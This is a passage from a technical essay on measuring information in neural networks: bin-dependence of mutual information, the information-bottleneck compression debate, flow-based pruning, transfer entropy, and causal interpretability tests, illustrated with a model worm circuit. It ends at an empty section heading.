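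With continuous inputs, the mutual information may not be finite. If a neuron's output spreads evenly between 0 and 1 as the stimulus varies, dividing that range into N equal bins gives log₂ N bits, which is 4.3 bits for 20 bins, 5.6 for 50 and 7.6 for 200. Each doubling of the number of bins adds one bit, and nothing in the neuron limits this growth.

The exact amount does fall when a network gives different inputs the same response. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs 0 for every negative total input and passes positive totals on unchanged. If one such neuron is silent for half of the 4,096 patterns and responds differently to each of the others, it carries 6.5 bits, and finer bins cannot raise that. The model worm's ASEL sensor loses information this way because it is silent for every decrease in salt. The worm's interneurons, by contrast, have S-shaped output curves that never become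 completely flat, so saturation brings their responses closer together without making them equal. For neurons like these, differences in measured information appear only after someone adds bins or noise.

### A claimed compression phase

The point became widely known through a dispute about how networks learn. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked information over the course of training rather than during a single response. Their networks sorted 4,096 equally likely patterns into two classes, using layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. The activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

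At each stage of training, the researchers divided every neuron's range into 30 equal bins and treated each layer as a single variable T. They then computed I(X;T), the layer's information about the input pattern, and I(T;Y), its information about the correct class. A graph with these two amounts as its axes is called the information plane. They repeated the procedure from 50 random starts, and the layers followed similar paths each time.

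The layers gained information about the class during the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second period the compression phase and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each adjustment from a small sample of the examples. They believed that compression largely explains why deep networks don't simply memorise their training data.

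By the argument above, though, the exact information about the input should hardly have changed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognized this difficulty, writing that for a deterministic function, mutual information cannot distinguish a simple rule from an almost random one, and that adding a little noise solves the problem. Their networks contained no such noise, but the 30 bins had a similar effect because they made nearby outputs indistinguishable.

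### Why the activation function mattered

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and saw the compression phase again (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019). When they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

They explained the difference with a single neuron. Let its input X follow a bell curve with variance 1, let its output be tanh(wX), and sort the output into 30 equal bins. The measured information then depends on the weight w as follows:

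| Weight w | Where the outputs fall | Binned information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | The two bins on either side of 0 | 1.0 bit |
| 1 | All 30 bins, almost evenly | 4.9 bits |
| 100 | Nearly all in the two outermost bins | 1.15 bits |

At all three weights, the exact output determines the exact input. But a tanh network's binned information tends to rise and then fall, because the network usually starts with small weights and has to enlarge them to learn anything nonlinear. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its positive values spread over more and more bins as the weight grows.

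Saxe and colleagues eliminated compression in most layers of the same tanh network by changing only the bins. They spaced the bins evenly along each neuron's total input, which packs them tightly near outputs of −1 and 1. When they used the computer's full numerical precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest layers, close to the output, lost information, and only near the end of training, when their outputs came too close to −1 or 1 for the computer to tell apart.

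Two networks that give the same output for every input can also receive different scores. Suppose a hidden neuron in one network multiplies the input by 10 and the output neuron divides by 10, while in the other network both neurons multiply by 1. If the input has variance 1 and an analyst assumes noise of variance 1 in the hidden neuron, the first hidden neuron carries ½ log₂(1 + 10²) = 3.3 bits and the second carries 0.5. Exact mutual information does not change under this rescaling, which is one reason researchers wanted to use it to compare networks.

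Information estimates based on binned activity can also violate the data processing inequality, the rule that later layers cannot gain information about the source. The network computes each layer from the previous layer's exact activity, not its binned activity, so the estimates can rise from one layer to the next even when the calculation is correct. The worm's layer percentages fell at every stage, but the inequality did not guarantee that they would.

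These experiments also contradicted the rest of the theory. Tanh networks compressed just as much when Saxe and colleagues computed every adjustment from the full set of examples, which removes the randomness that the theory says causes compression. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and others compressed while overfitting. Saxe and colleagues did find a narrower kind of compression. When 70 of 100 inputs were irrelevant to the task, a network lost information about those 70 as it learned, although its total information about the input did not fall.

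In linear networks, Saxe and colleagues could calculate mutual information exactly once they had assumed a noise level, but the answer still depended on that noise, which the network did not contain. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes a response charging that they "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". This charge misses their main point, since the answer depended on the assumed noise even when they estimated nothing.

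However, their contrast between activation functions was too sharp. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used estimators that adjust to a network's range of activity, with 50 random starts for each activation function. Some ReLU networks compressed and others did not. Several other functions without an upper limit also produced compression, though tanh produced the most. Shwartz-Ziv continued to defend the two phases in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). The later results make it plausible that something in these networks contracts during training, but the binned value is still not a measurement of exact information.

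### Noise inside the network, and clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues made the quantity meaningful by adding random noise to the output of every hidden neuron, during both training and use, so that the information between input and layer was finite and could change. A small amount of noise barely affected accuracy. A network for recognising handwritten digits made about 50 errors on 10,000 images without noise, about 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and about 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5.

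Goldfeld and colleagues trained a single noisy tanh neuron to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. As its weight grew, the four outputs first moved apart, and then the first three came together again as the tanh curve flattened. If the noise is small enough that all four outputs can be distinguished, the neuron carries 2 bits of information about its input, which falls to 0.81 bits once the three have merged. With larger noise, the three are indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rises as the two classes separate. Whether compression appears therefore depends partly on the noise level.

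In a noisy version of the network that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used, information about the input fell when a layer's responses gathered into clusters made up mostly of patterns from the same class. Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a constraint on its weights that prevented most neurons from saturating. The clusters and the compression disappeared. Accuracy on new examples was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint, so compression is not necessary for good performance on this task.

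They concluded that the earlier studies had measured clustering. Binned information in a deterministic network equals the entropy of the binned response, so it is high when responses spread over many bins and low when they fall into a few. A worm neuron's trace can likewise be read as a record of how far apart different changes in salt push its output at each moment. This separation is a real property of the network, but the trace measures it only at the scale set by the bins.

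The measure can still fail for large groups of neurons when the bins are coarser. In the digit network, Goldfeld and colleagues gave each neuron only two bins, yet the pattern across a layer still identified nearly all 10,000 images, so every layer scored about 13.3 bits throughout training. The researchers could detect clustering in single neurons and in the distances between responses, but not in the information carried by a whole layer.

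### Rising and falling estimates in the same networks

Binning is still the convention. In *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, Armano (2025) assumes that every continuous variable has been divided into bins, partly because the information could otherwise be infinite.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) uses divisions already in the network instead of bins that a researcher chooses. For any given input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off. All inputs that produce the same on/off pattern form a region, and within a region the network acts as a single linear function. Because the region is a discrete label, its information about the correct class, called routing information, can be calculated directly by counting.

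The study compared this measure with three standard estimators on 75 networks. One data set consisted of points in a plane, divided into seven classes, with a class entropy of 2.64 bits. In the five-layer networks trained on it, three of the four estimates rose with depth, while the other fell from about 2.6 to 2.4 bits.

| Estimator | What it measures | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Class information in the on/off patterns of this layer and all earlier ones | Rises |
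| Binning | Class information left after sorting each neuron in this layer into 8 bins | Rises |
| k-means | Class information in which of seven clusters the layer's response belongs to | Rises |
| Nearest neighbour | Class information in the layer's continuous activity, estimated from distances between responses | Falls |

These results are compatible because the four measures do not all estimate the same quantity. The routing measure can never fall from one layer to the next, because it keeps the patterns of all earlier layers and adds new ones. In a network without loops, the exact information in a layer's own activity can never rise from one layer to the next, by the data processing inequality. The fall in the nearest-neighbour estimate is consistent with this. Binning and k-means show that the classes become easier to tell apart when the activity is seen only coarsely, which can happen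 while the exact information falls.

An identity in the study connects the two main quantities. If Π is the region, T the layer's activity and Y the class, then

I(Y;T) = I(Y;Π) + I(Y;T|Π) − I(Y;Π|T)

The second term on the right is the information the activity gives about the class within a region. The third is the information the region adds about the class once the activity is known. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the nearest-neighbour estimate stayed near 2.7 bits across three layers, while routing information rose from about 0.95 to 2.0 bits. If both estimates are accurate, much of the class information in the first layer was in how strongly neurons responded, and in deeper layers more of it was in which neurons were on.

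The fall in the nearest-neighbour estimate needs some caution. In the last layer, 23 of the 30 networks trained on the seven classes were within 0.02 bits of the maximum, so the other 7 networks must account for the lower average. The estimator also has its own errors.

Routing information uses the network's own grid, which removes the analyst's choice, but that grid can still be too fine. If a network has so many regions that almost every example falls into a region by itself, the region identifies the example and therefore its class, whatever the network has learned. One wide network in the study, trained on randomly shuffled class labels, classified only 15.9% of new points correctly, yet its routing information about the true classes was 2.43 of the possible 2.64 bits. The method also cannot be applied directly to the worm model, whose neurons have S-shaped activation functions with no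 on/off boundary.

### Bins as a reader of limited precision

Defenders of binning can reply that no real reader has unlimited precision. A living neuron is noisy, and a difference smaller than the noise is useless to the cells that receive its signal. Bins have a physical basis when experimenters set their size from the noise floor of their recordings, as Izquierdo and colleagues note they usually do.

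The reply is strongest when the network itself limits how finely its activity can be distinguished. Noise set that limit in the networks that Goldfeld and colleagues trained, and a small number of activity levels set it in the classifiers of Ehrlich and colleagues. The model worm has no noise, so its 50 bins describe a hypothetical reader who can just about distinguish outputs that differ by 0.02. One could test whether that reader is realistic by rounding every neuron's output to 50 levels while the worm steers. If the worm still reached the salt peak as quickly, the task would not require finer differences.

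This supports the claim that a reader with that precision could learn little about salt from AIYR's output, but it doesn't establish that the information is absent. That weakens the earlier argument that AIZR could not have learned about decreases in salt from AIYR. AIYR's output does vary slightly with decreases, and a strong enough synapse could amplify the variation. The conclusion is still well supported, because AIZR lost much of its information when Izquierdo and colleagues blocked its gap junction.

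### Usable information

Another reply replaces the grid with a limit on what the reader can compute. Xu and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2020, under the name V-information. For a chosen class of decoders V, the usable information that a response R gives about a stimulus S is

I_V(R→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|R)

H_V(S) is the lowest average surprise any decoder in the class can achieve without seeing the response, and H_V(S|R) is the lowest any decoder in the class can achieve when it sees the response. If the class contains every possible decoder, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information.

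Together, the two neurons in the previous section's exclusive-or pair carry 1 bit about the message. A decoder that can only add up weighted inputs does no better than guessing, so the usable information for that class of decoder is 0 bits. If a later neuron computes the exclusive-or and outputs the result, the same decoder obtains the full bit. Unlike exact information, usable information can therefore rise from layer to layer. It captures the value a layer can add by making information easier to read, which the 12-bit argument leaves out.

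Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, applied a related idea to nine networks that classify photographs. They trained decoders to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from the layer's output, and measured the share of the variance that the decoders recovered. In seven of the nine networks, the share that a linear decoder recovered fell from nearly 100% in the first layer whose filters cover more than one position to between 10% and 40% in the last such layer.

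More powerful decoders recovered more than the linear decoder in layers that had fewer outputs than their inputs required, so the linear figures are lower bounds. The comparison between trained and random weights depended less on the decoder. The difference had the same sign with the linear decoder and the most powerful one in 18 of 20 cases. Spiridonov and colleagues avoid calling their measure Shannon information because it gives more weight to input features that vary widely.

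Usable information supports claims about what a particular kind of decoder can extract, but it doesn't give an absolute amount, because the result depends on the choice of decoder as it previously did on the choice of bins. Its advantage in a small network is that the wiring suggests which decoder to use. AIYL synapses onto AIZL, which multiplies the signal by a weight, adds its other inputs and applies an S-shaped curve. A researcher could ask how much that operation can recover about salt, which is closer to how the circuit works than asking what an observer with 50 bins could infer.

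### What held from 20 bins to 200

Izquierdo and colleagues answered this objection most directly for the worm. Their conclusions rely on which components carry more information and where each trace peaks and dips, and they checked that this pattern held when they varied the grid from 20 bins to 200.

The two invented neurons used earlier to illustrate AIYL and AIYR, with biases of 0 and −8, show what such a check can establish. For 2,200 evenly spaced stimuli, their outputs carry these amounts:

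| Equal-width bins | Bias 0 | Bias −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.7 bits | 0 bits |
| 50 | 5.0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 200 | 6.9 bits | 1.4 bits |
| 100 million | 11.1 bits | 11.1 bits |

The first neuron carries much more information than the second at every bin count from 20 to 200, so their order is reliable over that range, but the ratio between them depends on the number of bins. The first carries ten times as much as the second with 50 bins and about five times as much with 200. With 100 million bins, every stimulus has its own bin in both neurons, so the two measurements are equal.

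The check varied the number of bins but not their spacing, and spacing can matter more, as it did when Saxe and colleagues moved the bins in the tanh network. If each of 50 bins holds the same number of responses, both invented neurons carry 5.6 bits and the asymmetry disappears without any increase in resolution. A good reason to prefer equal widths here is that a synapse multiplies the output by a fixed weight, so equal differences in output have equal effects on the next neuron's total input. Equal-count bins would model a next neuron that could magnify the saturated neuron's tiny output range. The asymmetry between AIYL and AIYR is therefore a sound finding about what reaches the next layer through ordinary synapses, though the bin check alone doesn't prove it.

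Some features appear on any grid. One is the brief drop in the neck's information to almost zero when the dorsal and ventral outputs cancel, which finer bins don't remove because they cannot separate equal responses.

The durations are less secure, because the neck's 0.16-second delay and the 0.65 seconds for which information outlasts the sensors both depend on when a small difference becomes, or stops being, large enough to cross into another bin. Going from 20 bins to 200 makes each bin ten times narrower, and a voltage that decays exponentially with time constant τ takes 2.3τ longer to fall below a threshold ten times smaller. The reported check did not cover these durations.

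The dependence on the grid matters most for the claim that the worm preserves about half of the sensors' information, because that claim is about an amount. Dividing by the entropy of the stimulus does not remove the effect of binning the responses, so the figure applies only to the circuit as measured with 50 equal bins.

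## Does a neuron that carries information shape the decision?

A neuron may have no effect on what the network does, even if its trace looks the same on every grid. Mutual information measures how well an observer could identify the stimulus from the neuron's activity, not whether the rest of the network uses that activity. To test for a causal effect, researchers usually intervene by changing the neuron and watching the output.

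Intervening on neurons is easy in a simulation, but in a brain it can be expensive or irreversible. It would be useful to know how often recordings alone correctly identify the neurons that shape the decision.

### Why observation cannot settle the question

*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) gives two counterexamples. One is a neuron that carries a lot of information about the stimulus but whose outgoing connections all have a weight of zero. Its trace is high, but removing it does not change the network's output.

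The other is a neuron that carries no information about a message but controls whether the message reaches the output. Suppose one neuron carries a message M, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and another neuron, W, is independently 0 or −2, also with equal chance. A ReLU neuron adds the two and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When W is 0, the output equals M. When W is −2, the output is always 0, so over all the runs the output carries only 0.31 bits about M. If a researcher removes W, the output always equals M and carries the full bit. W's own trace is flat at zero even though W has a large effect on how much of the message reaches the output.

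In the model worm, the rhythm of the head swing is a gate of this kind. It is the same whether salt rises or falls, so it carries no information about salt, and a researcher who ranked the model's components by their traces would put it last. But without the rhythm, dorsal and ventral motor neurons that started in the same state would receive the same input and produce the same output. The neck bends according to the difference between the two outputs, so salt would no longer affect the worm's turns.

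No measure computed from recordings alone can remove the problem completely. Suppose neurons A and B always have identical activity, and the output copies A in one network and B in another. The two networks produce identical recordings, so any measure computed from those recordings is also identical. But silencing A destroys the output of the first network and doesn't affect the output of the second. To tell the networks apart, a researcher needs to know the wiring or intervene.

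### A measure of flow

Since observation can fail in principle, Venkatesh and colleagues asked how well it works in practice. They started from a theory of information flow that Venkatesh had published with colleagues in 2020. Its main requirement is that information about a message cannot vanish from the whole system and later reappear. The theory uses only observations so that researchers can apply it to recordings from systems they cannot alter.

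For the 2021 experiments, they defined the flow of a message M through a neuron V as

F_M(V) = max I(M; X(V) | X(V′))

where X(V) is the neuron's activity and V′ is a group of neurons in the same layer. The maximum runs over all such groups, including the empty one. A neuron therefore scores highly if it is informative alone or if it becomes informative once an observer also knows what some of its neighbours are doing. The values for the pairs of neurons used as examples so far are:

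| Neuron | Information alone | Information given its partner | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON neuron, with the OFF neuron as partner | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| One of two copies of a bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One of an exclusive-or pair | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The gate W, with M's neuron as partner | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The measure detects encrypted information that a single-neuron trace would miss, but it doesn't detect the gate. It also gives each copy of a bit the full score, although the network might still work if either one were removed.

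In these networks a neuron sends the same activity along all its outgoing connections, or edges, so the edges differ only in weight. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore defined the flow along an edge as the neuron's flow multiplied by the size of the edge's weight, which they call a heuristic. This definition handles the counterexample of the ignored neuron, because an edge with zero weight has zero flow. But it doesn't account for later edges, so a strong edge to a neuron that has no effect on the rest of the network would still have a high flow.

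Venkatesh and colleagues estimated the information by training classifiers to guess the message from the neurons' activity. If the message is a fair coin flip and the classifier is right with probability a, the activity carries at least 1 − H(a) bits, where H(a) is the entropy of an event with probability a. For example, an accuracy of 80% means the activity carries at least 0.28 bits. They calculated each conditional term as the difference between two such estimates and set any negative results to zero.

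### Pruning small networks edge by edge

The researchers were ultimately interested in the brain's reward circuit, where biases can lead to addiction or depression and where surgeons already implant electrodes. Simultaneous recordings from all parts of this circuit are rare, so they used biased artificial networks as a substitute. Each network had to predict a label, and the researchers also tracked a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, that should not influence the prediction. This let them measure both information about the label, called accuracy flow, and information about the protected attribute, called bias flow, in the same network.

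Venkatesh and colleagues generated their first data set artificially. Two of its three input features were informative about the label only for people with one value of the attribute, while the third was equally informative for everyone. They trained 100 networks on it from different random starting weights. Each network had three inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs, and therefore 15 edges. They removed each edge in turn, restoring it before removing the next, and compared its flow with the resulting change in accuracy or bias at the output.

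Edges with more flow tended to have larger effects, but the scatter was wide. In the first layer of edges, bias flow explained about 22% of the variation in how much the bias changed, and accuracy flow explained about 12% of the variation in accuracy. In the second layer, bias flow explained almost none of the variation in how much the bias changed.

The measure was more useful for choosing which parts of the network to edit. In a separate test, Venkatesh and colleagues ranked neurons and edges by the ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow and gradually shrank the weights of those at the top. On average, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. When they instead pruned the edges with the most accuracy flow relative to bias flow, bias rose and accuracy eventually fell. The rise in bias suggests that the network came to rely on its more biased features once it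 had lost the better ones.

Luck is an unlikely explanation, since the same amount of pruning had opposite effects on bias depending on which flow guided it. But the comparison doesn't show that the flow measure is the best guide, and Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that methods that train a network directly to be fair would probably reach a better balance. Those methods don't indicate which connections to change, though, and a surgeon or neuroscientist would need to know that.

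### Real data and deeper networks

The next data set, Adult, comes from the 1994 US census. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute was sex. Venkatesh and colleagues selected the records so that two thirds of the men and one third of the women had high incomes. They used the same small network and a slightly larger one with two hidden layers of three neurons.

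They also trained a network with five hidden layers of six neurons on MNIST images of handwritten digits. It had to distinguish 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, and its answer should not depend on whether the digit was odd or even. The table gives the correlation between an edge's flow and the change in accuracy or bias after the edge is removed, from the first analysed layer of edges to the last. A strong relationship would give values near −1, because removing an edge with more flow would reduce accuracy or bias more.

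| Network | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, one hidden layer | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Adult, one hidden layer | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Adult, two hidden layers | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| MNIST, five hidden layers | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, 0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, 0.03, 0.12 |

The relationship was strongest in the small Adult network, where accuracy flow explained about 59% of the variation in the first layer. It was weak in the last layer of every network. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to the two output neurons, which both encode the same yes-or-no answer, so cutting an edge to one leaves the other intact.

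In the MNIST network, the edge-by-edge relationship almost disappeared. The paper attributes this to the network's size, since removing one edge from a large network rarely changes the output much. Pruning many neurons, edges or paths together still produced the same kind of trade-off between bias and accuracy as in the smaller networks. Flow therefore still helped somewhat in choosing a group of targets, though it was of very little use for judging any single one.

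The estimator may also be part of the cause. For the MNIST network, Venkatesh and colleagues replaced the classifiers with a faster estimate based on correlations, which assumes the variables follow bell curves. It had given erratic results on the artificial data, where the relationship between features and label is nonlinear. On Adult, it overestimated the information but preserved the overall pattern. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the network's size from that of the cruder estimate.

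On Adult, they also used the fast estimate to compare the rankings with random pruning. Random pruning gave a trade-off that fell between those of the two opposite rankings. Removing whole neurons worked better than removing the same number of individual edges, which suggests that the neuron is the better unit to target.

### Comparing neurons across layers

Ranking all the neurons in a network by information can be a very poor guide to which ones matter to its decisions. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) measured how much each neuron in a trained classifier revealed about the correct class. They then removed neurons cumulatively, in order of information, and tracked the error rate. The removal was cumulative because their networks had more neurons than they needed, so losing any one often made no visible difference.

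In networks trained on MNIST, Amjad and colleagues found that the more informative neurons within a layer were the more important ones, at least when the neurons were ReLUs. When neurons from all layers were ranked together, removing the least informative first did more damage than removing neurons at random. Given the pattern within layers, this result is not strong evidence that information and importance have little to do with each other.

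The two results are an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose that removing either of two first-layer neurons, with 0.1 and 0.2 bits, lowers accuracy by 6 and 8 points respectively, while removing either of two second-layer neurons, with 0.5 and 0.6 bits, lowers it by 1 and 3 points. Within each layer, removing the more informative neuron lowers accuracy more, but the two largest drops come from removing the two least informative neurons overall.

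Individual neurons in later layers of the MNIST networks carried more information about the class. A first-layer neuron might detect a stroke that occurs in several digits, so it would carry little information about the class by itself even though many later neurons depend on it. Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing such values between layers. For the worm, then, AIYL's higher trace compared with AIYR is a better reason to test AIYL first than any difference between AIYL and a motor neuron.

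Measures that account for the other neurons can do better than traces of single neurons. When Hintze and Adami disabled groups of neurons in their digit networks, relay information predicted the damage better than group size did. Relay information accounts for the network's answer as well as the stimulus, so it comes closer to showing whether the network uses the information, although it is still based on observation.

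### Transfer entropy against known wiring

Transfer entropy is supposed to show which neurons influence which others. Checking this requires a network whose real influences are known. In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) evolved such networks for two tasks. Each had 16 neurons that were either on or off, connected by logic gates with two inputs and one output.

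In the motion task, a circuit received input from two neighbouring points at two successive moments and had to classify it as movement in one direction, movement in the other, or neither. In the sound task, it received signals from two ears with a short delay between them and had to identify which of five directions the sound came from. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami ran 100 evolutionary searches for each task, which produced 98 perfect motion detectors and 71 perfect sound locators.

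They recorded every neuron while the circuits performed the task on all possible inputs, computed transfer entropy between every pair, and counted any value above zero as a link. They compared these links with the real ones, which they worked out from the wiring and the logic, leaving out connections that could never affect the receiving neuron. They regard even the links worked out this way as an approximation, because several gates can write to the same neuron.

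| Average per circuit | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Real links found | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False links reported | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Share of real links missed | 30.2% | 19.1% |
| Share of absent links reported as real | 6.4% | 15.0% |

The false-alarm rates in the last row look low because most pairs of neurons have no link. Sixteen neurons form 256 ordered pairs, including each neuron paired with itself, and only about 19 are real links in a typical motion detector. Even a small error rate among the other 237 produces more false links than true ones. Of the links inferred from transfer entropy, about 46% were real in the motion task and 38% in the sound task.

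Gates that combine two inputs caused the missed links. For an exclusive-or gate, the transfer entropy from each input alone is zero. For an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, it is 0.31 bits from each input. These add up to 0.62 bits, which is 0.19 less than the output's entropy of 0.81. False links can arise when periodic signals happen to line up. Some false links ran opposite to the only direction in which influence was possible.

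These conditions were nearly ideal because the neurons had no noise, the researchers recorded all of them, and one previous time step contained everything relevant about the past. Recordings from a brain would add further errors. Raising the threshold above zero removes some false links, but it can't recover missed ones.

The worm study is less prone to false links. Izquierdo and colleagues used transfer entropy only to compare connections they already knew existed, so they could not mistakenly link unconnected neurons. They could still misjudge how much a connection mattered, and they checked two of their conclusions by intervening.

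### Blocking the worm's gap junctions

Izquierdo and colleagues intervened by blocking gap junctions. Blocking the AIZ junction created an imbalance between the two AIZ neurons, but blocking the AIY junction did not change the existing imbalance between AIYL and AIYR.

These results support the proposed route from AIZL to AIZR much more strongly than transfer entropy does. If the AIZ junction had only connected two neurons that received the same information separately, blocking it would have left them with equal amounts of information. The AIY result rules out the junction as the cause of the imbalance there, and it fits the explanation that the neurons' biases cause it.

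Blocking a junction stops information, but it also removes any steady push that one neuron's voltage exerts on the other. This can move the receiving neuron onto a flat part of its output curve. In an invented example, a neuron's own synapses bring it to a voltage between −8 and −4 depending on the salt, and a junction of strength 0.5 links it to a neighbour whose own synapses supply a constant drive of 18. The formula for joined neurons puts the voltage between −1.5 and 1.5, so with a bias of 0 the output ranges from 0.18 to 0.82. With the junction blocked, the output stays below 0.02 and falls into one of 50 bins, so all the measured information disappears even though none of it came from the neighbour.

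A more precise test would keep the junction but hold the neighbour's voltage at its average. This would probably give the same result in the worm. AIYR's output varies clearly only with the largest increases in salt, so AIZR's own synapse can supply little information about anything else.

Both tests measured the information inside the neurons, not how well the worm steered. They show that the AIZ junction is a cause of AIZR's information, but not that the worm needs this information to find salt. To test that, one could block the junction, let the worm crawl in a salt gradient and compare its score with the original. More information flows to the motor neurons through AIZR than through AIZL, so it is reasonable to expect the score to fall, but the worm might manage with what AIZL supplies.

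### What a causal explanation requires

Researchers who study large AI models face the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's hidden activity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), points out that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures mutual information. A probe can succeed on activity that has no causal connection to the output, so Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervening on the network.

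Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out the standard more formally. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, on which evidence for one rung does not justify a claim on the next. Applied to AIZR, the rungs would be:

| Rung | Question about AIZR | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does its activity vary with salt? | A trace |
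| Intervention | Does changing its activity alter how the worm turns? | Trials with the neuron altered |
| Counterfactual | Would the worm have turned differently on this particular swing if only AIZR had been different? | The same swing with that one change |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled data. Counterfactual claims about a small deterministic network are easier to test, because a researcher can restore the starting state, repeat the same stimulus and change one neuron. The worm model has this advantage over an animal, which never repeats a swing exactly.

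An intervention also supports less than people often claim. In one example, changing a layer's activity makes a language model refuse a request. This shows that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but refusal may have other mechanisms, and the change may not work on new kinds of request. Sharkey and colleagues describe related failures with circuits, the groups of components that researchers identify as responsible for a task. A circuit can reproduce a model's average behaviour well but its behaviour on individual inputs badly, and the result can depend on how the researchers carried out the intervention.

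Some networks also contain backup components that take over when others fail. Removing a component that the network normally uses may then have no effect, so the test can produce a false negative. Removing the component together with its backup could reveal its role, which is another reason to remove components in groups.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for a continuous chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. They contrast this with statistical relevance, where one thing merely changes the probability of another. They also adopt three tests, due to the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, of whether a pattern of activity represents a property:

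- Information: the activity carries enough information about the property for a probe to read it.
- Use: removing that information makes the network worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: putting in activity from a different case makes the network treat the present case as if it had the property.

A trace covers only the first of these, but the model worm would allow all three. For example, a researcher could record AIZR's activity while salt rises and replay it while salt falls. If AIZR's activity represents the change in salt, the neck should shift towards the turn it would make for an increase. The shift might be incomplete, since AIZL would still signal the actual decrease. Replaying the activity is a stronger test than silencing the neuron because it predicts a particular error rather than a general loss of performance.

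By this standard, the worm's information architecture is not a causal explanation by itself, because most of its arrows come from statistical measures. The analysis of the motor neurons' gates is much closer to one. It uses the equations to trace a change in salt to a difference between the dorsal and ventral outputs and then to a turn, with each step causing the next.

This standard can be stricter than a task requires. Sharkey and colleagues accept that correlations may sometimes be enough if they still hold in new situations. For instance, a monitor that looks for signs of deception inside an AI system might be useful even if it cannot separate features that recognise deception from those that cause it. A trace is enough to read a signal for as long as the correlation lasts, but anyone who wants to change the behaviour needs to know what causes it.

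### Measuring what a neuron adds to the output

Another approach is to stop measuring activity and to measure its effect on the output directly. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, do this with a method called CODEC. A simple version of a neuron's contribution is

contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

where h is the neuron's activity and ∂y/∂h is how much the output y changes for a small change in h. A neuron with an activity of 3 and a slope of −2 contributes −6. It is highly active, but it pushes the output down, which neither its activity nor its mutual information with the stimulus would show. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has a slope of zero and contributes nothing, so this measure passes the test that a trace fails.

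The slope at a single point can be unreliable, so Melander and colleagues mainly used its average along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. They studied ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each of 50,000 images, they computed how much every channel contributed to the score of the network's top answer. A channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same feature at different positions. They then used a second network to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. For comparison, they repeated the analysis on the channels' activity instead of their contributions.

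To test the groups, they removed the most important channels from the group most closely associated with each class. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the top two groups, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced networks that could recognise the target class and little else. Across all 1,000 classes, selecting channels by contribution identified the necessary and sufficient ones more reliably than selecting them by activity, and fewer removals were needed to destroy recognition of a class.

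This is good evidence that researchers who know a network's weights should use them to choose targets. It tests information traces only indirectly, because the comparison was with groups found from activity, not with a ranking by mutual information. Weights also had the advantage over activity in a vision transformer, a different type of image network, though removing channels worked less well there.

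Contributions can also miss a neuron that affects the output. In the earlier example, suppose M is at 1 and the gate W is at −2. The total is −1, so the output and its slope are both 0. The simple formula therefore gives W a contribution of zero, as does averaging along a straight path from a baseline where both neurons are at 0. But removing W would change the output from 0 to 1. When W is 0, its contribution is again zero because it has no activity. In this example, only an intervention reveals the gate's effect.

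The method also needs the slopes, which come from the network's equations. A neuroscientist who has only recordings can't compute them without first fitting a model. Melander and colleagues used such models to study the retina, analysing artificial networks that reproduce the responses of real cells. Their retina results are hypotheses about which cells drive which responses, and experiments on the retina would have to test them.

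### When a trace is good enough to choose a target

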